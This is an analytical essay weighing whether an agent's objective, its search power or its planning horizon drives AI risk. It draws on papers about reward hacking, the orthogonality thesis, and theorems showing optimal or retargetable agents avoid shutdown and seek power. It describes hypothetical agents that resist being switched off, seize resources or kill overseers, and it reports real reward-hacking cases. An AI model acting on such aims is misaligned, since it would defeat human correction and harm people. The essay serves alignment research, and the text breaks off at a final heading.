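# Where the danger in a maximising agent lies: its objective, its search power or its planning horizon

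## What is a maximising agent, and which three parts of it could carry the danger?

A maximising agent compares plans and carries out the one it expects to score best by its objective, the rule it uses to score outcomes. Simple examples are a chess program that plays the move with the best evaluation and a route planner that returns the fastest road home. The idea comes from economics, where it describes people and firms. AI researchers borrowed it to describe what they wanted to build. In the 2000s, a few writers began to argue that a capable enough machine of this kind could do enormous damage even if nobody built it to do harm.

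People who share that worry disagree about its source. Some blame the objective because designers leave things out of it. Others blame the search because an agent that compares enough plans will eventually find one that nobody wanted. Still others blame the time horizon because an agent whose goals extend into the distant future has reasons to secure its own position now. The objective, the search and the time horizon are all parts of one formula.

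### The decision rule

Let P be the set of plans the agent compares. The agent picks the plan p in P with the highest value of

E[ Σ γ^t·u(s_t) ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … up to T.

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t if the agent follows p, and u(s_t) is the score the objective gives that state. E stands for expected value, since the agent rarely knows exactly what will follow from a plan. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes each further step into the future count for less. At γ = 0.9, a point of score fifty steps away is worth about 0.005 of a point today, while at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.6. T is the last step that counts.

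The content of the objective sits in u: what it rewards, what it penalises and what it ignores. Search power sits in P and in the picking. It covers how many plans the agent effectively compares, how varied they are and how reliably it finds the best-scoring one, so an agent can search badly in two ways: the winning plan never enters P, or it is in P and the agent misses it. The horizon sits in γ and T, which together fix how far ahead outcomes still matter to the agent. (How many steps ahead it can work out consequences is a different quantity, and so is the length of a training episode, though people call all of these "horizon".)

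The formula is an idealisation. Some theorists argue that any sufficiently optimised agent will behave as if it followed a rule like this, because an agent that doesn't will keep losing resources for nothing. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) doubts that argument but uses the rule as an assumption about what competent pursuit of a goal looks like. Tarsney points out that the rule doesn't limit what the goal can be, since maximising expected score is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

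### The same machinery serves any objective

In 2019, OpenAI demonstrated this by accident while training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Human raters chose the best of four continuations of each passage. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusted GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. A further term, the KL penalty, kept GPT-2 from drifting too far from its original way of writing. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, a sentence or two, and γ was 1.

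OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A code cleanup had accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while staying fluent. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run had finished.

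In the formula, u became −u and nothing else changed. The training worked as well as before, but what had been learned about raters' dislikes was now used to produce the text they disliked. Strictly speaking, the maximiser here is the training procedure, which searches over settings of the model's weights instead of plans; GPT-2 itself was not weighing up options. This is also an anecdote about a single run, without measurements, but it is hard to think of a cleaner case of changing only the objective.

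The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general point the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (*The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom 2012). "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and doesn't imply wisdom. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they intended.

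How much the orthogonality thesis rules out depends on the version. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two. The strong version says that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any environment, while the weak version says only that each pairing is compatible in some environment. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

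*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario, described below, highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values can be separated. The paper argues that they are linked in evolved creatures, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be right about organisms, but it doesn't refute a claim about which agents are possible. In the GPT-2 run, the knowledge of English and the scoring of English were separate enough that a stray minus sign reversed the scoring without damaging the knowledge. The objection is stronger for a system that acquires its skills and goals together, in the same training, because there may be no single sign change that would reverse only the goals.

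### Means that suit almost any end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), that some of the behaviour of unknown agents is predictable even if their goals could be anything. He used the example of a robot that only wants to win chess games. It has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games, and a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would improve its play. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the same reasoning leads the robot to rob banks to pay for chess tutors and to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. The robot bears the roboticist no ill will, but its objective has no term that counts against murder.

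Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a few means, such as survival, resources and keeping their goals intact, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. His argument was informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, later proved that optimal policies tend to seek power for most reward functions in certain environments. Philosophers including Gallow and Thorstad dispute how much such arguments establish.

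Changing any one part of the formula can prevent the chess robot from hurting anyone. If u includes a heavy enough penalty for harming people, attacking the roboticist no longer scores best. If P is small enough, the robot never considers the attack. An ordinary chess program, for example, compares only chess moves, so a plan involving the roboticist never comes up, however much it would help. If the horizon is so short that only the present move counts, losing power tonight doesn't lower the robot's score. Bostrom makes a longer horizon an explicit condition, since his argument for self-preservation begins from an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". The thesis also depends on search power, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that such means would serve it.

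The best-known illustration of both theses is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, perhaps because a well-meaning team of programmers made a mistake. The superintelligence resists any attempt to change its goal, and turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Asking for fewer paperclips might not help much. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 of them. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long as checking didn't lower its score and no other action scored higher.

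### When the score and the wish come apart

Real objectives go wrong less spectacularly. A proxy objective is the objective a system actually has, where that differs from what its designers want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers would reject. In an example from the GPT-2 paper unrelated to the bug, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise, telling raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. For news articles, the trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Raters preferred its output to human-written summaries in 84% of comparisons. The researchers thought the human summaries were better, and suspected that raters were checking for copied text because it was quick.

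Later reward models have similar biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how preference models, which stand in for human judgement in training, respond to features such as verbosity. On average, these features correlated positively with the trained models' preferences (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy and a true objective hackable if the proxy ranks one policy (a rule for acting) above another and the true objective ranks them the other way round. In one of its examples, an owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but tells a cleaning robot that each room is worth 1. If the robot has time to clean either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen alone, the attic and bedroom score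 higher on the proxy, 2 to 1, although the kitchen is worth more to the owner, 3 to 2.5.

If the same robot has time to clean all three rooms, it cleans them all. That is the best plan by either measure, so the error in u does no harm. Whether a flaw in the objective does harm therefore depends on which plans are available, and a larger P can make things better or worse. Skalse and colleagues account for this in their definition, which always refers to a particular set of policies. They prove that if the set contains every policy, including ones that act partly at random, every pair of proxy and true objective is hackable apart from trivial cases, such as a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does.

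Hackability in this sense means only that reward hacking is possible. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by how a policy actually performs. It occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than some base policy would have done. In a traffic simulation, cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps to a motorway, which kept motorway traffic flowing but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. The overall result was worse than typical human driving.

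### How bad is dangerous?

None of this yet amounts to catastrophe. To say where the danger lies, we need some idea of what counts as catastrophic, and falling short of the best possible outcome is too low a bar. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two reference points. The first is baseline value, which is what the designers would get if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this is detrimental, but that includes a robot that knocks over a vase, so the definition also needs a measure of degree. The second reference point, orthogonal value, supplies one. It is the value of a course of events that carries no information about what humans want. People have long arranged the world to suit themselves, and orthogonal value is roughly what remains when that arrangement is gone. The further an agent moves things from baseline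 towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic its performance.

They chose that second reference point over the worst possible outcome because the worst outcome is what a capable, malicious agent would aim for. The usual fear about AI is of an agent like the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is merely unrelated to ours and which wrecks things as a by-product. The GPT-2 bug was different because it trained the model towards the opposite of what raters wanted, and few design errors reverse a goal so exactly. Its consequences were also closer to those in the vase example than to a catastrophe.

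### The three claims

Each claim says what happens when one part of the rule changes and the other two stay fixed.

- The content claim: hold P, the quality of the search, γ and T constant, and change what u rewards, penalises or leaves out. That change alone can turn a safe agent into a dangerous one, or a dangerous one into a safe one.
- The search claim: hold u, γ and T constant, and let the agent compare more plans, or more varied ones, or find the best-scoring one more reliably. The danger grows, even with an objective that did no harm under weaker search.
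- The horizon claim: hold u, P and the quality of the search constant, and raise γ or T so that later outcomes count for more. The danger grows, even with an objective and a search that did no harm when only the near future counted.

Holding the other parts fixed is easier in theory than in a real system. A longer T makes little difference if P contains only short plans, so in practice the two tend to grow together. The line between content and horizon is also partly a matter of convention. Marklund and colleagues represent a designer's preferences by a reward function and a discount factor together, which makes γ part of the objective.

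Stated this way, the three claims are compatible, and the chess robot example suggests that all of them could be true. People who argue over which part carries the danger usually mean one of three stronger claims.

People who say the danger lies in one part may mean that a fault there is necessary for danger, or that it is sufficient whatever the state of the other two parts. In Omohundro's story, faults in all three parts are necessary, because repairing any one of them would save the roboticist. The GPT-2 run is evidence that a fault in the objective's content is not sufficient. Its objective was about as wrong as an objective can be, but the system could only write a sentence or two, and it produced nothing worse than obscene text.

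Or they may mean that a part is the best place to intervene, which is a practical judgement that doesn't follow from either of the other claims. Bostrom makes this kind of judgement when he recommends giving a superintelligence philanthropic values. So does Omohundro, who thinks attempts to constrain a self-improving system are hopeless and wants human values built in. But Tarsney's list of premises in the case for catastrophic risk includes a separate one that it is hard to be confident before deployment that an agent has the values its designers intended. Tarsney is unsure whether this premise will prove true. If it does, fixing the objective could be an unreliable safeguard even if every disaster required a bad objective, because the fix would be hard to check. Engineers can at least check the discount factor γ used in training, though the trained system may not discount the future at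 that rate.

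## Is the danger in what the objective says?

The argument that the danger lies in the objective has three premises. People value many different things. Any objective that designers write or train will leave out some of them. An agent that maximises such an objective will give up the omitted things, however precious, for small gains in what the objective includes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the first premise with a wish. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you ask a genie to get her far from its centre. The genie throws her out. You wanted her alive and unhurt, but your wish specified only distance. You could add her health to the wish, but it would still leave out many other things you care about.

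The second premise covers two ways of making an objective. Designers who write one by hand forget things, as Mickey Mouse does in *Fantasia* when he enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called the scene a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Designers who train an objective from human ratings don't have to list everything, but the objective reflects whatever the raters overlooked or rewarded by mistake.

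The third premise is the least obvious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. But why would the agent go that far, instead of just neglecting people's health a little?

### Two goods and one budget

Suppose a town cares only about its factory's output, x, and its river's condition, y. Both draw on the same budget, so x + y can be at most 4. Output is worth 1 − 2^(−x) to the town and the river is worth 1 − 2^(−y), so the first unit of either is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, and so on. The river's condition can also fall below zero, when the factory saves money by dumping waste in it. The first unit of damage costs the town 1, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. At −4 the river is dead and can't get worse.

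The town starts at x = 1, y = 3 and hands the factory to an agent whose objective is x alone.

| Output x (the agent's score) | River y | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The first step is an improvement, so anyone watching would conclude that the objective works. The agent continues because each further step raises its score. The last unit of output is worth 0.004 to the town, but producing it does 8 worth of damage.

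The outcome depends on how far the river can fall. If a dam or a law kept y from dropping below 2, maximising the same faulty objective would leave the town at the best available point. If y could fall no lower than 0, the town would end up somewhat worse off than it began, but not catastrophically so.

### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and people's utility rises with every one of them. Improving any attribute uses up resources, which are limited, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent receives a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The agent optimises completely, meaning that it eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score the world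 allows, or raises the score without limit if there is no highest one.

The first theorem is that if this process settles, every ignored attribute ends at its floor. The proof is short. If an ignored attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts, and score higher, so the process wouldn't have settled.

Ending at the floor needn't be terrible, as the river with a dam shows. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every level of utility, however low, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level. (The exact condition is that, for every level, the set of possible states at or above it is compact.) Then for any such level, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy ignores, there is a floor low enough that complete optimisation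 drives utility down to that level or below. Diminishing returns like the town's, with two technical assumptions, are enough to meet the condition. Conversely, where the condition fails, an agent can fully maximise at least one incomplete proxy without doing that much harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on the first two, which are easier to measure. The designers' utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting point whichever two of the four they score.

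The theorem is a good argument for the third premise, but it rests on strong assumptions. It assumes complete optimisation, which is an assumption about search power. A weaker agent that stopped at the second row of the table would have left the town better off. The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed, and the paper shows that people can avoid the collapse under certain conditions by revising the proxy along the way. Finally, the theorem doesn't establish whether real omissions have low floors, although for human survival, at least, the floor is about as low as it could be.

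### How large does the error have to be?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but doubts that this matters much. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not worrying. An agent would need a far worse fault to disempower humanity. It could assign much less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than it should, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it could value some other achievable goal so highly that reaching it outweighs the disvalue of disempowering people, which he calls "rapid swamping". Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he also cares about other people and the rule of law, so he doesn't rob banks.

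The town example partly supports Thorstad. If the agent's objective counts both goods, with the right diminishing returns, but puts 10% too much weight on output, the agent stops at roughly x = 2.07 and y = 1.93, and the town gets 1.499 instead of 1.5. If the river's weight is cut to a sixteenth of output's, the river still gets no worse than 0. The agent would kill the river only if that weight fell to about one part in 4,000. Omitting a good means giving it zero weight, so the theorem covers the most extreme case of underweighting.

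An objective of 1.1x + y counts both goods at nearly equal rates but ignores diminishing returns. Every unit moved from the river to the factory adds 0.1 to the agent's score, so the agent moves all of them and the town ends at −14. This seemingly small mistake has the effect Thorstad calls rapid swamping, so we can't judge whether misalignment is "slight" from the weights alone.

Neth's 2026 criticism of the theorem leads to the same conclusion. According to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit an attribute entirely, whereas a proxy might respond to everything people value and still be simpler than their values. Cross and colleagues then identify a condition under which some proxies of this second kind are also catastrophic.

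Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate an objective must be before designers can rule out catastrophe. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The agent gives the first three the same values but values the collision at 1, so it crashes the trains despite agreeing with people about three quarters of the possible states. Cross and colleagues prove that if the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, a single wrongly valued state can make an objective catastrophic. With ten switches, one error among 1,024 settings could be enough.

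This result shows that such an objective could slip through, but not how often training would produce one. To cause the collision, the agent has to overvalue it enough to rank it above every other setting. If the agent had overvalued an unnecessary turn instead, the trains would have run late. Thorstad can fairly ask for a reason to expect the dangerous kind of error.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) suggests that people who give feedback tend to reward things that are useful as well as things that are good in themselves, so a learned objective mixes the two. In the paper's simple example, an agent that optimises even a slightly mixed objective does very badly by the true one. This makes serious errors more likely, although the example was built to be sensitive to exactly this mistake.

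Real cases of faulty objectives are much milder. In one that Thorstad describes, an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value keys for their own sake and hoarded them when they were plentiful. Thorstad says that many known cases involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misgeneralisation the catastrophe argument needs.

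### Does a system that understands us need a better objective?

Thorstad's other reason for doubt is that we no longer have to spell our goals out. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

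An older form of this objection concerns a machine that is told to make people happy and fills the world with smiley faces. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* recounts critics' reply that nobody could call such a crude reading of happiness intelligent. On this view, a machine clever enough to outwit humanity is clever enough to know what we meant.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would know, but they distinguish understanding a moral precept from being motivated by it in *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A lecture on ethics doesn't reform a serial killer, they write, and ChatGPT talks people with psychosis out of taking their medication even though it seems to know that they should take it and sleep regularly.

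I would put the trouble with the GPT-4o test slightly differently.

The cancer goal was only part of the prompt. The model's own objective, so far as it has one, came from training and made it refuse. The test is decent evidence that a clumsy instruction won't turn a well-trained model into Russell's machine, but weak evidence about what objective training produced, because the model was only describing what it would do and had no way to act.

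The 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* makes a more careful case for optimism. It separates the problem of specifying what people value from that of getting a machine to care about it, and argues that MIRI's researchers used to treat both as hard. GPT-4 made the first problem look easier because it can judge whether an outcome is good about as reliably as an ordinary person, though the essay doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer.

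Even the first problem may be only partly solved. A maximiser looks for the outcomes that score highest, including any that score highly only because the scoring is wrong. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares recognising pictures of cats with producing the most cat-like image possible. A rough concept of a cat is good enough for recognising pictures but may fail badly when used to produce that image.

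### Does training produce the goals its designers intend?

Yudkowsky and Soares now mainly emphasise the second problem. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss", meaning an AI that shares nearly all our values but lacks one or two. Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to differ from ours much more than that.

The book's website argues that many different motives produce the same behaviour in training. It gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and training would reward all of these equally. These motives would lead to different behaviour only when the AI got new options. In the same way, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people did not rush to donate when sperm banks opened.

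The training data for chatbots doesn't clearly separate what helps a user from what makes the user say it helped. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that models have learned to flatter by something like instinct, as squirrels hoard nuts. Flattery is good evidence that training can instil the wrong goal, but it doesn't come close to showing that the wrong goal would be lethal.

Carlsmith thinks training a language model differs from evolution in an important way. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them care about it directly. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, so training is more likely to make them care about those things. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *If AIs are trained on human data* that this makes the odds better but still not good, much as monkeys at typewriters are more likely to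 produce one act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare.

Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence but ignore its good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. That seems right. If the flattery is evidence of what training instils, so are the many cases in which models follow instructions sensibly.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a little concern for people might not protect us from an AI with mostly strange goals, because having some human-like values is different from having all of ours at a low weight. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or an AI might hold us to the values of the 2020s forever. In the town, a small weight on the river protected it surprisingly well, but only because the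 agent correctly understood what a healthy river was.

Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes. He grants that if its values aren't exactly right, the result is probably worthless to us. But he denies that we need to build that kind of AI. An AI that refuses to lie or to resist shutdown, whatever the consequences, may tolerate errors better, because its concept of lying can be slightly off as long as it rules out the dangerous actions the AI actually encounters.

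### If nearly every objective is dangerous

The strongest arguments for the content view also weaken it, because they apply to objectives with very different content. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes, and gives conditions under which virtually any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. To specify a safe one, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe whatever the objective, as when a robot running an untrained neural network falls over and stays down.

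If they are right, replacing paperclips with digits of pi, or with cures for cancer, changes what the agent eventually makes but does little to change how it treats us on the way. Carlsmith thinks that, by the usual argument, even an AI with perfect long-term values would seize control, though it would then do something good with it.

An objective's content still matters, because it separates the few safe objectives from the rest. It also separates objectives that score outcomes from rules that forbid certain actions outright, and Marklund and colleagues' result doesn't cover such rules. But if nearly all outcome-based objectives lead to the same dangerous conduct, the differences between them can't explain it. The cause must be something the agents pursuing them share, such as the power of their search or how far ahead their goals extend.

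## Do most objectives lead an agent to seek power, however hard it searches and however far it looks?

Bostrom and Omohundro argued from examples such as the chess robot and the paperclip maximiser, but a sceptic can ask whether these are typical. Turner and colleagues tried to answer by counting how many of the objectives an agent could have make it best to keep or gain power.

In a large class of simple environments, most objectives lead an agent to seek power, as long as the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. A follow-up paper showed that the agent doesn't have to maximise for this to happen. If both results carry over to real systems, which several philosophers doubt, it is harder to blame the danger on the content of the objective or on maximising as such.

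### Counting objectives

Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent sees which state it is in and takes an action, which moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number, so it serves as u in the decision rule.

For a given starting state and policy, the visit distribution lists how often the agent will visit each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γ^t of a visit. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's total score. The visit distributions available from a state don't depend on the rewards, so they describe what the agent can do from there whatever its goal. A state with more of them leaves the agent more options.

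Power, in ordinary speech, is something like the ability to achieve a range of goals. The paper turns this into a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the best total score an agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if an agent placed there could do well by many different goals.

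"Most reward functions" also has a precise meaning. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whenever we take a reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions support the claim as go against it. This definition allows ties, so "most" can be weaker than it sounds, although the theorems include conditions that rule out a tie in every case. It also gives every shuffled version the same weight, whether or not an engineer would ever build an agent with that objective.

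### Shutting down or entering the hall

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or walk into a hall, from which it goes to one of three rooms and stays there forever. It has four possible end states, three of them reached through the hall. The reward for every state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that no state has an advantage.

Call the reward for being off x, the reward for the hall h, and the reward for the best of the three rooms m. Shutting down scores higher when

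x > (1 − γ)h + γm.

At γ = 0 only the next state counts, so the agent compares x with h, and shutting down is best in half of all cases. As γ approaches 1, the hall's reward stops mattering and x has to exceed the rewards of all three rooms. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the share of cases in which shutting down is best falls towards a quarter. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact probability is 1/2 − γ/4, which is 37.5% at γ = 0.5 and 27.5% at γ = 0.9.

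With the same evenly spread rewards, the hall has a POWER of 0.75 and being off has a POWER of 0.5, for every γ between 0 and 1. Yet an agent that looks only one step ahead has no tendency to go to the hall.

The figure of a quarter doesn't depend on how we draw the rewards. If the four end states get the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order, the off state gets the 10 in 6 of the 24 possible orders.

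Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of end states. Being off is a single end state from which the agent can reach no others, so if at least two others are available, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Similarly, in the video game *Pac-Man*, walking into a ghost ends the game, while surviving leaves thousands of possible endings open. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

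Other results in the paper hold for every γ, but they require the more powerful option to contain an exact copy of the weaker one, step for step. The hall doesn't meet this condition because its rooms are one step further away than the off state. All the theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite, fully observable world. The researchers expected their main conclusions to extend beyond these conditions but hadn't proved that they do.

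### Agents that don't maximise

Whether the agent chooses optimally does not matter much. A satisficer is an agent that accepts anything that meets a threshold. Suppose one cares only about where it ends up, and the end states are again worth 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order. It accepts any end state worth at least 5 and chooses evenly among those that qualify. The off state qualifies in half of the 24 orders, and the satisficer then picks it half the time, so it shuts down in a quarter of cases, as often as the maximiser does.

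Lowering the threshold to 2 doesn't raise the chance of shutdown, which is still a quarter. The off state now qualifies three quarters of the time, but two other states qualify with it, so the agent picks it in only a third of those cases. Even an agent that always picked the worst end state would shut down in a quarter of cases.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) explain why such different agents behave alike. They simplify *Pac-Man* to three endings: death by ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. They assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in all six possible ways. The last column below applies the same six assignments to a satisficer with a threshold of 5.

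| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser's choice | Chance that the satisficer dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | 1/2 |

The maximiser dies in two of the six rows, or a third of them. In either of those rows, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's would make it survive. The satisficer's chance of dying also averages a third.

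Changing either agent's goal settings redirects its choices. Turner and Tadepalli call this retargetability. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from the first set, some rearrangement of those settings would make it choose from the second. Their main theorem, proved simply by counting settings, is that if a procedure has n such rearrangements for every setting, and no two of them produce the same result, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

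The settings don't have to be utilities. One procedure in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It has no preferences, yet five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. The paper also describes a "stubborn" procedure that chooses death whatever utilities it receives. Rearranging the utilities doesn't change its choice, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also prove that a procedure is retargetable in this way if its choices depend only on the outcomes' expected utilities and the larger set of outcomes contains enough copies of the smaller set. This result covers maximisers and satisficers. It also covers quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of plans, if their source of plans treats all outcomes alike.

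Turner concluded that agents that decide by expected utility are hard to align because they are so easy to redirect, not because they maximise too hard, as is usually thought. When most of the available outcomes are bad, there are a great many wrong ways to set the goal for every correct one, and asking the agent for less than the maximum doesn't remove them.

This is a good argument against relying on a satisficer to shut down when asked. But it makes alignment hard only if designers are likely to end up with the wrong settings, and we can't infer from the theorem how likely that is.

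### Choosing outcomes and choosing actions

An agent that picks an outcome at random is also retargetable, and it can be dangerous even though an agent that acts at random seems harmless. Turner and Tadepalli liken this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. If Pac-Man moves at random, a ghost soon eats him, but if he picks a random ending from the whole game and competently makes his way there, he will usually have to stay alive for a long time first.

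So the theorems apply even to agents that don't maximise, as long as they can find their way to the outcomes they pick. The paper's longest example concerns *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. The reward depends on which items the player is holding at the end. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room. Changing the rewards couldn't make it go anywhere else, because it never discovered what was outside that room.

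Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key and one of the others a sword. If the key is worth more, the trained player may stay in the first room, but if we swap the two rewards, it leaves to get the sword. The better algorithm is retargetable because it has discovered more options. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that discovering more options makes algorithms more retargetable in general, and that training methods impress us partly because we can point them at many different outcomes. In 2022 they thought that agents trained by reward were safe mainly because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to gain power.

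The same game gives a reason to think the horizon matters. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder on the first move, and it has four other actions to choose from. If rewards are shuffled among the five actions, an agent that scores only its immediate action will choose something other than the ladder four times out of five, and die. An agent that scores where it will be a thousand steps later will usually take the ladder, because almost all of those later situations require it to be alive. Both agents are retargetable, but only the second tends to preserve itself. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, though also less useful.

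### Does avoiding shutdown mean taking over?

Thorstad argues that to show AI agents are likely to cause a catastrophe, we would need to show that they are likely to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues show instead that agents tend to avoid shutdown. That would explain why we couldn't switch off an agent that was already trying to take over, but it gives us no reason to expect an agent to try. Thorstad calls this substitution of one claim for another "premise shifting".

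The formal definition of POWER supports his complaint, because it covers some innocent behaviour. According to the paper, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks POWER when it puts itself in a better position to save whales.

Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, where they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they present this as an extrapolation and say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others. Thorstad is therefore right on this point about what they proved. His objection doesn't affect the result about shutdown, however, and an agent that resists being switched off would be a serious problem even if it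 had no wider ambitions.

### Would real training pick a goal at random?

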